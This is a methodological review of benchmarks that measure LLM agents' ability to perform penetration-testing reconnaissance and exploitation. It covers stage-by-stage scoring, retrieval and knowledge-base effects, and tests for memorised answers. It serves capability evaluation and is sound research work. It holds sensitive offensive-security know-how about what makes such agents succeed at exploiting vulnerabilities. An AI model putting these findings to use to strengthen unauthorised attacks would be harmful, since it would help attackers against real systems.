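Giving the models the correct goal for each step, which is ground-truth injection within a single stage, raised the average to 0.50. Asking them to reason step by step without the goal raised it only to 0.31. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out what the next step should achieve, although the goal also gives away part of the answer.

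### Replacing stages with expert answers

Stage scores do not measure how much each stage affects the final result. To investigate this, the researchers built a simple pipeline in which GPT-4o carried out the stages in order and passed each output to the next stage. They then replaced its early outputs with the experts' answers. They ran each version three times on each of the 12 scenarios, for 36 runs per version.

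| Stages replaced with expert answers | End-to-end success | Equivalent number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 11 of 36 |
| Gathering | 0.50 | 18 of 36 |
| Gathering and filtering | 0.53 | 19 of 36 |
| Gathering, filtering and decision-making | 0.67 | 24 of 36 |

Gathering produced the largest gain, raising the success rate by 0.19, compared with 0.14 for decision-making, although *PentestEval* stresses the gain from decision-making and calls that stage a major bottleneck. Filtering added one successful run, which could easily be chance. The final success rate is also uncertain. The paper says the last version succeeded in all three runs on seven scenarios and in one or two runs on the other five, which would make at least 26 successes in 36 runs, or 0.72.

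The decision-making stage can give a priority of zero to a weakness that does not apply, so it may have corrected some of GPT-4o's filtering errors. The small gain from filtering therefore does not mean that GPT-4o filtered well. Once the experts supply the priorities, the quality of the earlier lists hardly matters.

The gains also depend on the order in which the evaluator replaces the stages. If a pipeline needs two stages to succeed, and each independently succeeds half the time, the pipeline works 25% of the time. Perfecting either stage raises this to 50%, and perfecting the other raises it to 100%. The stage the evaluator fixes last therefore appears to be worth twice as much, although the two are identical.

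*PentestEval* replaced stages in only one order, so its results don't show how the bottlenecks rank. They do support the narrower conclusion that better lists of candidate weaknesses helped this pipeline considerably. To compare stages, an evaluator should also improve each one alone. For filtering, that means applying the experts' judgement to the model's own candidate list, with its errors and omissions, instead of substituting a perfect list.

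A model's score on a stage tested separately may also differ from its score on that stage in a full run. The isolated filtering test used a list that experts had prepared. In a full run, the same model would filter the list it had gathered itself, in which most entries may be wrong, so a filtering score of 0.55 on the experts' list may not carry over. Evaluators can measure the difference by running the filtering stage on both lists.

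The experiment also cannot show how much success depends on collecting information, because even the unaided pipeline began with the fixed target profile. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), these agents must make sense of varied tool output, keep to a coherent strategy over many steps, and decide when to switch to another line of attack. A test that supplies a tidy profile and asks one question at a time requires little of any of these skills.

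### Does reconnaissance depend on reasoning?

The results from *PentestEval* suggest that models struggle to interpret what they are given. Khurana and Jain, by contrast, conclude that success in reconnaissance is associated with a broad set of tools and a short-term record of what the agent has already seen, and that deep reflection contributes little. They see exhaustive enumeration as the main difficulty and think that analysing the same replies for longer wastes effort if no new information arrives.

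The review rates each system from 1 to 5 on capabilities such as planning, memory and tool use. Of the six best reconnaissance systems, five scored at least 3 for planning and five scored at least 3 for tool use. At least 60% of the top performers scored 3 or more for memory. The review also describes a version of PentestGPT, an early penetration-testing assistant, that analysed responses at length but did worse than simpler agents that explored more widely.

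This is suggestive, but six systems are very few, and the weaker ones may have had many of the same features. The ratings come from published descriptions of systems that differ in many ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of one capability. Two people independently rated a sample of the papers and agreed well (0.81 for reconnaissance, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the review calls its reliability figures provisional. Across all security tasks, though, the review names planning and reasoning as the main drivers of success.

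*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence from tests of six systems on practice machines. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PentestGPT and PenHeal completed 100% of the reconnaissance subtasks, AutoAttacker completed 75% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63%. Completion rates for exploiting known vulnerabilities ranged from 23% to 80%.

These figures are high, even for older models, but they mostly measure activities such as scanning a network or listing its services. Completing a scan is much easier than working out which weaknesses the results give evidence of. Five of the six systems also needed between four and seven human interventions during reconnaissance, and only PenHeal needed none.

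The study then added features to the three systems built from several cooperating modules. Without shared memory, these systems had repeated scans and credential checks. Adding shared memory raised overall subtask completion by 4 to 14 percentage points, which supports the claim about short-term state. Adaptive planning, which lets an agent revise its plan after a failure, produced the largest gains in two of the three systems, 20 and 27 points. The study measured these gains across the whole penetration test, so they do not show which feature helps reconnaissance most.

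Huang and colleagues also attributed half of the systems' gaps in tool and task coverage to information buried in long prompts, and only 8% to missing knowledge about tools. More scanning would probably have worsened the gaps caused by buried information, since the systems were already overlooking relevant text in their context.

A case from *PentestEval* points the same way. Several systems, all using GPT-4o, received an identical server response containing a fragment of source code that revealed a hidden page. The stage-by-stage pipeline updated its list of weaknesses and identified the page as a candidate. PentestGPT first pursued known flaws in the software's components and turned to the page only when those attempts failed. PentestAgent followed a fixed routine based on weakness types and never picked it out. The model and the observation were the same, so the difference came from how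 the surrounding program told the model to use new evidence. (The response came after an initial exploit, so this was not reconnaissance in the strict sense, but the inference is of the same kind.)

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources define reconnaissance differently. Khurana and Jain reviewed agents that had to gather their own information, and reasoning cannot make up for a page the agent never opened. *PentestEval* gave its models the observations, but the models still misread version ranges and overlooked applications.

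An evaluator can test whether an agent has trouble collecting information or using it by running the agent twice, once from the beginning and once with a complete target profile. If the score rises from 40% to 75% with the profile, the agent was mainly failing to collect information. If it rises only to 45%, the agent had trouble using the information, and more scanning tools are unlikely to help much.

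### Results for 2026 models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published comparable gathering and filtering scores for 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws. These are errors in an application's own rules, such as one that lets a shop's customer claim the same refund twice. They resemble the application-specific weaknesses that the older models handled poorly.

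In black-box tests, Claude Opus 4.8 found 19.7% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 15.9%. In grey-box tests, where the tester has some inside information, Opus 4.8 found 26.5% and Sonnet 4.6 found 21.2%. With the extra information, Opus 4.8 found nine more flaws but still missed 97. In a smaller comparison of ten black-box and ten grey-box cases, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in four of the 20 and Opus 4.8 in three, too small a difference to rank them.

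Comparing these scores with the 0.17 from *PentestEval* is not a good way to measure progress, because the flaws are different and the newer agents had to explore the application themselves instead of starting from a finished profile. A low score could therefore mean that an agent never reached the relevant function, or that it saw the function but missed the faulty rule.

*AgentXploit* (2026) separates discovery from exploitation more cleanly. Its benchmark has 72 real vulnerabilities in 12 software projects related to AI agents. In an analysis-only mode, the grader compares the reported attack path with the known one, without running the program. In an exploit-only mode, the system receives a correct description of the vulnerability, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The main score is still end-to-end success, and the two modes help explain the failures. However, the system can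 read the project's source code throughout, so the analysis-only mode tests inference from code rather than from the partial clues that a black-box tester sees.

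## Measuring what retrieved documents add

An agent that names the wrong weakness may have misread the target, searched for the wrong thing, or found the right record and misjudged whether it applied. Scoring each stage separately doesn't always distinguish these errors, because one stage can include both searching for records and choosing between them. An evaluator can tell these errors apart by keeping the target the same and changing only the reference text the agent can read.

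### Four information conditions

Suppose the test targets run Cresswell Board, an invented forum program. The evaluator can give the agent four different amounts of help.

| Condition | What the agent can read | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | The target's replies and pages | Identify the weakness by reasoning and from memory |
| Search | Observations and a searchable collection | Write a query, recognise the right document and check that it applies |
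| Document supplied | Observations and the right document | Check that the document applies |
| Weakness named | Observations and the name of the correct weakness | Later work, such as demonstrating the weakness |

In a hypothetical test, the agent identifies the weakness on 30% of targets from observations alone, 50% with search and 80% when given the document. The 20-point gain from search is a net figure, because misleading documents may have turned some right answers into wrong ones. The agent does 30 points worse when it has to find the document itself. On the remaining 20% of targets, it fails even with the document, either because it misapplies the document or because it never made the observation needed to check it.

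Naming the weakness answers the identification question, so this condition has to be tested on a later task, such as demonstrating the flaw in the test environment. If the agent succeeds on 60% of targets when it is told the weakness and on 45% when it has only the document, its success rate drops 15 points because it has to infer from the document that the weakness is present.

A supplied document can also reveal the answer. An agent that always receives the one record that applies can be right without checking whether it applies. The evaluator should therefore include targets where the supplied record doesn't apply, for instance because the server already has the fix.

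The observations-only score includes the effect of anything the model learned about the product in training. If Cresswell Board were famous, the model might reach 75% without any documents, and search would appear to add little. The instructions, the number of steps allowed and everything else should be the same in all four conditions. Each target should appear in every condition so that easier targets can't explain a difference in scores, and each run should start with a fresh context.

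### With and without the CVE description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They reproduced 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are public but still unpatched on the target, and gave a GPT-4 agent a browser, a terminal and web search. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it.

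Failed reconnaissance explains only part of the drop. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in 5 of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of them. So ten of the 14 failures began with a missed identification, while in the other four the agent found the weakness but couldn't exploit it. The description probably helped with the exploit as well, since such descriptions often specify the faulty function and how it fails.

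Without the description, the agent could still search the web, so the experiment compares a supplied document with web search, not with only the agent's observations. The result alone doesn't show whether the agent searched badly or hardly searched at all.

These figures count a success if any of five attempts worked, which favours guessing because an agent can make five different guesses and needs only one to be right. Over single attempts, the success rate with the description was 40%. GPT-4 identified a larger share of the vulnerabilities published after its training cutoff (56%) than of the whole set (33%), whereas recall from training data would produce the opposite pattern. But the samples are tiny, and no whole number out of the 11 post-cutoff vulnerabilities rounds to 56%.

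### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, and added information in steps. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. The scores below are for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, running in the OpenHands agent program.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
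|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a trace of the functions running at the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the fixed source code | 17.1% |

The description, typically about 24 words long, nearly tripled the success rate. The crash trace and the patch each added about four points. Each level keeps the material from the one before, so these gains don't show how useful a crash trace would be to an agent with no description.

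GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the tasks even when it was given the patch. Most of those failures can't be due to lacking a description of the flaw, so more documents about the flaw would probably help little. An evaluator who saw only the level 1 score might have blamed missing information.

The jump from level 0 to level 1 has a second cause. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it succeeds only if it triggers the one in the answer key. Across the whole evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched versions, and some exposed real flaws that nobody had reported. With a description, the agent learns both how the flaw works and which flaw counts as a success. The same effect can occur in reconnaissance when a target has several weaknesses and the answer key contains only one.

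CyberGym supplies source code at every level, so it doesn't test reconnaissance from the outside. Its design carries over better than its scores.

### Separating reasoning from knowledge

Extra text can also make a model perform worse. In *LLM4Vuln*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) treated a model's verdict on a piece of code as the result of several inputs that can be changed independently: retrieved vulnerability knowledge, surrounding code, prompt style and help with formatting the answer. They tested six models on 147 vulnerable and 147 non-vulnerable pieces of code written in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), Java and C/C++.

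Each model judged the code using only its own knowledge, with an original report about another vulnerability, or with a summary of such a report. The researchers kept the reports separate from the test items. For Solidity, the reports dated from January 2021 to July 2023, and the test code came from projects audited later. They also had GPT-4.1 rename functions and variables and rewrite comments, so that models would be less likely to recognise code from their training.

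The effect of retrieval depended on the model and the programming language. On Solidity, retrieval nearly doubled the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of the three models not trained for extended reasoning. On Java and C/C++, models correctly identified fewer vulnerabilities with retrieval in 89 of 96 combinations of model and settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the common flaws in those languages, whereas Solidity flaws more often concern a program's own business rules.

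The output of models trained to reason at length showed that a report about the wrong type of flaw could lead a model to concentrate on that type, find nothing and declare the code safe. Retrieved knowledge generally made models answer "not vulnerable" more often, which increased both correct and incorrect negative answers. An evaluation with only vulnerable targets would have counted the additional incorrect answers but not the additional correct ones.

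However, the instructions changed along with the documents. Prompts without a report included an instruction to use past knowledge of vulnerabilities, while prompts with one included an instruction to judge the code "based on this given vulnerability report". A model given an unrelated report could reasonably follow that instruction by checking only for the flaw in the report and answering no. An evaluator can avoid this by using the same instruction in every prompt, stating that the context may contain documents and that some may be irrelevant.

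Keeping the reports separate from the test items prevents the model from simply retrieving the answer. This isn't always possible in reconnaissance tests. If the agent has to name a CVE ID for an unfamiliar product, the collection must contain the answer, and the test's difficulty depends on the other documents in the collection.

### The decoupling study

The main difficulty in interpreting *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* is the size and contents of its collection. The researchers rebuilt 70 web targets from Vulhub and Vulfocus, two public collections of vulnerable software environments. The largest group, 27 targets, had injection flaws, which let an outsider's input run as a command or database query. A controller rebuilt each target before every run so traces of an earlier attack couldn't affect the next one.

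The study uses two metrics. Targeted vulnerability recall is the share of targets for which the agent outputs the correct CVE ID. Functional success rate is the share of targets that the agent then exploits. Ground-truth injection supplies the CVE ID whenever the agent misses it, so every target counts in both metrics.

The researchers also tested agents with and without a knowledge base, which they describe as a set of verified proof-of-concept templates (patterns for short programs that demonstrate a flaw). Without it, agents relied on what the underlying model had learned in training. In the terms used above, the recall scores compare the observations-only condition with the search condition, and the exploitation scores measure what agents can do once somebody has named the weakness.

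Five open-source agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, attempted a subset of 50 targets. The totals in the last row are sums of the published counts.

| Agent | Identified without knowledge base | Identified with it | Exploited without knowledge base | Exploited with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 27 | 45 | 33 | 45 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 29 | 43 | 29 | 40 |
| RedAmon | 28 | 43 | 29 | 37 |
| Decepticon | 24 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
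| NeuroSploit | 26 | 42 | 27 | 31 |
| All, out of 250 | 134 | 217 | 142 | 188 |

Recall rose from 54% to 87%, and exploitation from 57% to 75%. The researchers also tested Hexstrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI on the full set of 70 targets, each with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. In those tests, recall rose from 46–61% to 80–87%, so the large effect doesn't depend on one model or on the choice of subset.

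The two metrics sometimes moved in different directions. With the knowledge base on, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 in CyberStrikeAI raised recall from 59 to 61 of the 70 targets but lowered exploitation from 54 to 45. A single end-to-end score would have combined these two changes.

The study compares an exploitation rate of up to 90%, measured with the knowledge base, with recall of about 50%, measured without it, and concludes that agents are much better at exploiting weaknesses than at finding them. Hexstrike-AI, the agent that reached 90% exploitation, also had 90% recall with the knowledge base. Without it, its exploitation rate was 66% and its recall was 54%. For the five agents combined, exploitation was ahead by only 8 cases in 250 without the knowledge base, and recall was ahead by 29 with it.

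### The 51 missed weaknesses that agents could exploit

Better evidence for the study's conclusion comes from 51 cases in which an agent without the knowledge base missed a weakness but exploited it once told about it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* calls this "masking" because an ordinary end-to-end test would have recorded these cases as failures, hiding the agent's ability to exploit the weakness.

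In the 50-target runs without the knowledge base, agents found the weakness 134 times out of 250 and missed it 116 times. The paper reports the 51 cases in its discussion of those runs, so they most likely belong to the 116 misses, but it gives no breakdown by agent. The published totals are consistent with any number of such cases from 8 to 114, and also with the 51 coming from the 70-target runs, which had 134 misses.

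If the 51 are among the 116, agents exploited 44% of the weaknesses they had missed, compared with 68% (91 of 134) of those they had identified. The missed weaknesses were therefore harder to exploit on average, even after the agent knew what they were. A test that stops after failed reconnaissance underestimates how many weaknesses agents can exploit, but applying the 68% rate to the missed weaknesses would overestimate the number.

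The researchers attribute the misses to agents failing to pick out the relevant details from long, messy scan output. Some of the evidence supports this. The evaluation supplied the CVE ID, and the paper mostly describes it as supplying nothing else. An agent that can exploit a flaw after receiving only its number must usually have known about the flaw already but not connected it to what it had observed.

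The effect of the knowledge base suggests another explanation. At least 83 of the 116 misses disappeared when it was switched on, even though the targets and their replies were just as messy. Many agents may have seen enough to recognise the product and the faulty function but not known which CVE ID to give. The knowledge base could also have helped agents read the scan output by showing them which version details and distinctive replies to look for, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

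To find out why agents without the knowledge base miss CVE IDs, an evaluator could also ask them to describe the vulnerable component. If they describe the right component in 80 of the 116 cases, they mostly lacked the ID. If they do so in only 10, they had trouble collecting or using the observations.

### Did the knowledge base contain the answers?

Suppose a product called Cresswell Board has 40 public CVE records and the target has the flaw described in one of them. An agent that searches a general database has to use the target's version and settings to choose among the 40. If the collection contains only one record about Cresswell Board, because the evaluator wrote it for this target, the agent only has to recognise the product's name. Recall would rise sharply, even if the agent never checked whether the record applied.

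*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* doesn't explain how large the knowledge base was, how the researchers chose its entries or whether it covered anything beyond the 70 targets. It lists the 70 environments "together with standardized prior-knowledge contexts" among its contributions, which suggests that the researchers prepared at least some of the reference material alongside the targets. However, that phrase may instead refer to the information supplied after a failed identification. All five agents had similarly high recall scores, between 84% and 90%, as one would expect if the knowledge base had narrowed the choice to a few candidates, but a large knowledge base with a very good search system could also produce such scores.

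Scoring by CVE ID makes this problem worse because it rewards look-up. The study also reports recall without precision, so an agent could in principle score 100% by listing every CVE ID in a small knowledge base.

An answer key with one CVE ID per target can also exaggerate the effect of retrieval. In *PenForge*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a web agent on 40 targets and noticed that it sometimes succeeded with a different kind of attack from the one the benchmark listed. They recommend recording every vulnerability in a target and every successful way to exploit it. If the key leaves some of these out, retrieval may appear to help only because it steers the agent towards the expected answer.

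The decoupling study provides good evidence that a well-matched knowledge base greatly increases how often agents name the expected CVE ID, but much weaker evidence about whether agents get better at working out what is wrong with a target.

### What happened when other studies removed retrieval

Studies have found much smaller effects when the collection is less likely to contain the answer. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *CRAKEN*, added retrieval to an existing agent and ran it on 200 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden flag. The collection held 1,298 write-ups of how people had solved other challenges. They left out all write-ups from the competition that supplied the test, so that the agent couldn't look up the solutions.

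With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 38 solved challenges to 42, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35 to 37, and GPT-4o from 21 to 23. GPT-4.1 fell from 27 to 23, and DeepSeek V3 from 6 to 4. In total, the five models solved 127 of 1,000 without retrieval and 129 with it. Shao and colleagues present the results as an improvement for most models, but differences of two to four challenges could easily be due to chance.

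Which documents the model retrieved mattered at least as much as whether it retrieved any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19% of the challenges without retrieval, 21% with write-ups, 17.5% with code examples and 16% with attack scripts. With all three collections together, it solved 15.5%, so adding the code examples and attack scripts more than cancelled the apparent benefit of the write-ups.

The system's own checks may partly explain this. It used a language model to grade the retrieved documents, and only 43.8% passed as relevant. Of the hints it then wrote from the documents, 72.7% failed a check for claims the documents didn't support. These automatic grades can be wrong, but they show that search quality and the quality of the text that reaches the agent are separate things to measure.

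Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing agents and tested the agents on 22 web challenges. Four agents scored higher without a knowledge base. Cruiser improved from 42 to 57 points, LuaN1ao from 83 to 90, CyberStrike from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest from 48 to 49. The other two scored lower, with XBow-Comp falling from 77 to 71 and CTFSOLVER from 88 to 84.

Part of the explanation is in the logs. Cruiser's knowledge base included examples of passwords, and the agent kept to those patterns at a simple login page. Without the examples, it tried other possibilities and got in. In another case, an agent read the right kind of document, but it wasn't detailed enough to solve the challenge. The agent gradually gave up on the correct type of flaw and looked for others. XBow-Comp once retrieved two relevant texts, tried the approach from one, failed, and never returned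 to the other.

Agents also used retrieval rarely. LuaN1ao completed a search of its knowledge base in only 22 of its 44 runs, and Cruiser did so in 9. This makes it hard to attribute a seven-point difference for LuaN1ao entirely to retrieved text. An evaluator who reports only scores with and without retrieval can wrongly conclude that retrieval doesn't help when the agent seldom used it.

CTFSOLVER automatically ran the verified scripts in its collection against every page it discovered, without relying on the model to decide to search. This reliably helped on a challenge built around a known CVE. Peng and colleagues conclude that knowledge bases helped consistently only when they contained tested scripts for specific known vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the decoupling study, where the collection consisted of such templates. Retrieval seems to help most when the collection contains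 the specific answer, and much less when it contains only advice or similar cases.

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds online search and retrieval to its agent because a model's training may cover security techniques poorly or be out of date. The agent also differs from earlier ones in how it checks and debugs its own actions, so a higher overall score wouldn't show how much retrieval contributed. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a more controlled comparison that added one feature at a time, with retrieval last, after summaries and a structured task list. The effect of retrieval is the difference between the last two versions. However, the test used one model on two machines, so it could detect only a very large effect.

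### A stricter test of retrieval

A better test would use a large collection that the evaluator didn't build around the targets, such as a saved copy of a public vulnerability database. If the test includes invented products, the evaluator can add records for them in the same format. The collection should also contain documents that resemble the right one but don't apply.

Suppose a target runs Cresswell Board 3.6 with file previews on and guest posting off. The right record describes a preview flaw in versions 3.4 to 3.6. Each record that nearly matches the target tests for a different mistake.

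| Near-miss document | What the agent probably ignored if it accepts the document |
|---|---|
| A Cresswell Board flaw in versions 3.0 to 3.5 | The version |
| A flaw in version 3.6 that requires guest posting | The configuration |
| A preview flaw in Cresswell Wiki 3.6 | The product |
| A preview flaw in version 3.6 for Windows, when the server runs Linux | The operating system |

Some targets should have no matching document. The agent should report that nothing in the collection fits these targets and describe any weakness the observations reveal. Without such targets, an agent that always accepts the closest search result will look better than it is.

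Evaluations should score finding a document separately from applying it. For example, an agent might be tested on 100 targets, 80 with a matching record and 20 without. It opens the right record for 60 of the 80, a finding score of 75%, and draws the correct conclusion from 54 of those 60, an application score of 90%. On the 20 targets with no match, it wrongly reports a match for 9, or 45%. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't show that this agent reads records well but is poor at recognising when it hasn't found the right one.

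The application score may be biased because the 60 records that the agent found may belong to targets with clearer clues, where the conclusion was also easier to reach. Running all 80 targets again with the document supplied gives a fairer estimate. For each search run, the evaluator should record whether the agent searched and whether the right document appeared in the results. An agent that never searches needs different instructions or tools, while one that overlooks a document at the top of its results has trouble judging relevance.

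A control condition can test whether the content of the documents matters by giving the agent documents of similar length chosen for a different target. If the agent scores 50% with no documents, 42% with the unrelated ones and 60% with its own search results, then irrelevant text lowers its score by 8 points, and the benefit of good retrieval may be larger than the 10-point net gain.

The evaluator can also give a partial hint. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* proposes this for future tests on unknown flaws. If the agent fails to identify the flaw, the system would supply only the vulnerable page, the input field and the general type of flaw. Combined with a question about the weak component, such hints would let the evaluator measure how much help an agent needs without making the score depend on whether it can produce a CVE ID.

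## Testing for remembered and looked-up answers

A model can name the right weakness without inferring it if it learned the answer in training or finds a published answer during the test. These two problems need different remedies. Blocking web search doesn't stop a model from remembering an answer. Using a target created after the model's training ended does, but the model can still look up a solution that someone has posted since then.

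Evaluators have four main tests for whether a model remembered or looked up its answers. Each test works indirectly, by changing how useful a remembered or published answer would be and measuring the effect on the score.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Split items by training cutoff | Whether a model does better on weaknesses published before its training ended | Whether memory is the reason, since older items may differ in other ways |
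| Use live or newly written targets | How well a model does when nobody has published a solution | How much of a lower score comes from harder targets |
| Block or log web search | Whether the agent used a published solution during the run | Whether it remembered one |
| Rename products or change facts | Whether a familiar name or a familiar answer affects the result | Whether a repeated answer came from memory or from habit |

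### Splitting items by training cutoff

A cutoff split sorts the weaknesses in a test by whether they became public before or after the model's training cutoff. A higher score on the older group is some evidence that the model remembered answers from training. The method is easy to apply because it needs only dates, and it works even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

An item's date doesn't always show whether a model could have seen it in training. The year in a CVE ID may be the year someone reserved the number, and people sometimes discuss a flaw in public before its record appears. Developers also give only approximate training cutoffs. An evaluator can reduce the resulting errors by leaving out items published within a few months of the cutoff.

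*PentestEval* includes a cutoff comparison for its nine models. The researchers conclude that older vulnerabilities gave no consistent advantage across the stages, but the results for the individual stages look less reassuring.

| Stage | Models that scored higher on older weaknesses | Older score minus newer score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering (Jaccard) | 9 of 9 | +0.10 to +0.30 |
| Weakness filtering (Jaccard) | 7 of 9 | −0.23 to +0.32 |
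| Attack decision-making (agreement with experts) | 7 of 9 | −0.09 to +0.30 |
| Exploit generation (share that work) | 0 of 9 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| Exploit revision (share repaired) | 1 of 9 | −0.48 to +0.06 |

Models did better on older weaknesses at some stages but not at others, so "no consistent advantage" is accurate. But memory adds little in filtering and exploit generation, where the model receives the details of the weakness, and more in gathering, where it has to decide what to search for. Gathering is also the stage closest to reconnaissance, and all nine models did better on older weaknesses there.

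That still doesn't show that memory was the cause, because the newer group also includes the 83 weaknesses that are undisclosed or have no CVE ID. The models rarely found these by searching, so even a model with no memory of any vulnerability would score lower on the newer group.

For the more recent models, these 83 weaknesses make up most of the "newer" group. Only 13 of Claude 3.7's 96 "newer" weaknesses are CVEs published after its cutoff, and only 11 of Qwen-Plus's 94 are. The comparison of old and new weaknesses is therefore mostly a comparison of weaknesses with and without a CVE ID.

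These results don't show whether this mixture explains the whole difference. If it did, we would expect GPT-3.5 Turbo to have a small difference, because weaknesses without a CVE ID make up only 38% of its newer group. Its difference was small, at 0.12, but DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest, at 0.10, even though these weaknesses make up 77% of its newer group.

The agreement between the nine models is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine worked on the same 12 scenarios, so if the older weaknesses are easier to find, they are easier for all nine models. The search service used the live web, where there are usually more articles about a weakness from 2019 than about one from last year. That helps any model that can search, regardless of what it remembers.

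One fix is to remove the 83 weaknesses and compare only CVEs. For GPT-4o, this would leave 155 older and 53 newer CVEs, enough for a usable comparison. For Claude 3.7, it would leave 195 older CVEs and only 13 newer ones.

### Comparing two models on the same items

A better design uses two models with different training cutoffs. In *PentestEval*, the cutoff is September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and October 2023 for GPT-4o. These cutoffs divide the 208 CVEs into 72 that both models could have seen in training, 83 that only GPT-4o could have, and 53 that neither could have.

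Suppose the later model beats the earlier one by 10 points on the first and last groups of CVEs, but by 25 points on the group in between. The later model's general advantage evidently accounts for 10 of those 25 points. The other 15 appear only where the later model could have seen the answer and the earlier one couldn't. Differences in difficulty are less of a problem here because both models face the same items, but the evaluator must assume that the later model's general advantage would otherwise have been the same in all three groups.

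A simple split by training cutoff can show the opposite of what memorisation would predict, with models scoring higher on newer items. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, tested whether models could recognise vulnerable Java code, and reported each model's F1 score on all items and on those published after its cutoff. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on all items and 0.528 on the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.444 to 0.480 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.296 to 0.323, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older items were harder.

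That is plausible, but each model judged only 200 pieces of code. About one item in eight in the full test set predates GPT-4o's cutoff, so if the sample had the same mix, GPT-4o's difference depends on roughly 25 items. The results show that a difference in difficulty can be large enough to hide any benefit from memory, not that the models had forgotten what they learned.

The problem gets worse when the newer group is tiny. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 tasks built from 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core parts of those operating systems. Only four of the CVEs have 2025 identifiers, with one task each, and three of those four are Windows flaws. Without a sample exploit to start from, the best agent solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks.

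Splitting these tasks at the start of 2025 would produce an apparent memory effect even if there were none. At its average success rates on the two operating systems, the agent should solve about 35% of the older tasks and 18% of the newer ones, because the newer group is mostly Windows. The newer group also has only four tasks, so one extra success would raise its score by 25 points. With so few tasks, describing each one is better than comparing percentages.

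### A study in which familiarity made no difference

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, report that contamination gave no measurable advantage. Their benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains 417 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, each with the vulnerable code and the patched code. Of these, 314 date from before 2025 and 103 from 2025. Eight unmodified models averaged 44.3% on the older code and 44.7% on the newer code. (Guessing would give 50%, but some models often declined to answer, which counted as an error.)

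As a more direct check, the researchers gave three models further training on five public vulnerability datasets, which produced 15 new versions. About 60% of the older CVEs in the benchmark appear in at least one of those datasets, so they could compare results on CVEs that were in a version's further training data with results on CVEs that weren't. None of the three model families did consistently better on the CVEs in that data. For example, one version improved by 33.2 points on those CVEs and by 36.0 points on the rest.

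The best unmodified model scored only 52.1% overall. Models that had memorised usable answers should have done much better than that on the older code, so this is fairly good evidence that these models hadn't. It is weaker evidence about models that succeed at a task, which are the ones whose success an evaluator needs to explain.

Zibaeirad and Vieira also looked at why the overlap didn't help. A fix for a flaw often changes several functions, and automatically built datasets label all of them with the CVE ID. A model may therefore have trained on a harmless function with the right CVE ID and never have seen the vulnerable one. For all eight overlapping CVEs they checked in one dataset, the vulnerable function was only in the part held back from training. Other samples were labeled with the wrong type of weakness.

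They estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples gave the model nothing useful to memorise. Their counts don't support that estimate, because the two main faults cover at most 137 samples, or 49%. A shared CVE ID is still a poor sign that a model has seen the answer, so an evaluator should check whether the training data contained the same text, question or conclusion.

The result may not carry over to reconnaissance because the tasks differ. These models received a piece of code and had to say whether it was vulnerable, and knowing that a certain CVE exists in the Linux kernel hardly helps with that. In a reconnaissance test, a model sees a product's name and must say what is wrong with the product, a link it would learn from the many articles about a famous flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira say that contamination may still matter elsewhere.

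### Using live or newly written targets

The most direct way to prevent contamination is to test models on targets that didn't exist when they were trained. Capture-the-flag competitions provide a steady supply of these, because organisers normally keep the challenges private until the event begins.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five such competitions in July and August 2025. All the agents shared one account to avoid filling the scoreboard with artificial teams. A program between the agents and the competition kept a separate record of each agent's progress and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. This way, one agent's success didn't reveal anything to the others.

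They also ran the agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. The two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, were each tested with three models. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

| Agent and model | Solved on the reused benchmark | Solved in live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 9.7% |
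| D-CIPHER, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| EnIGMA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| D-CIPHER, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 5.7% |
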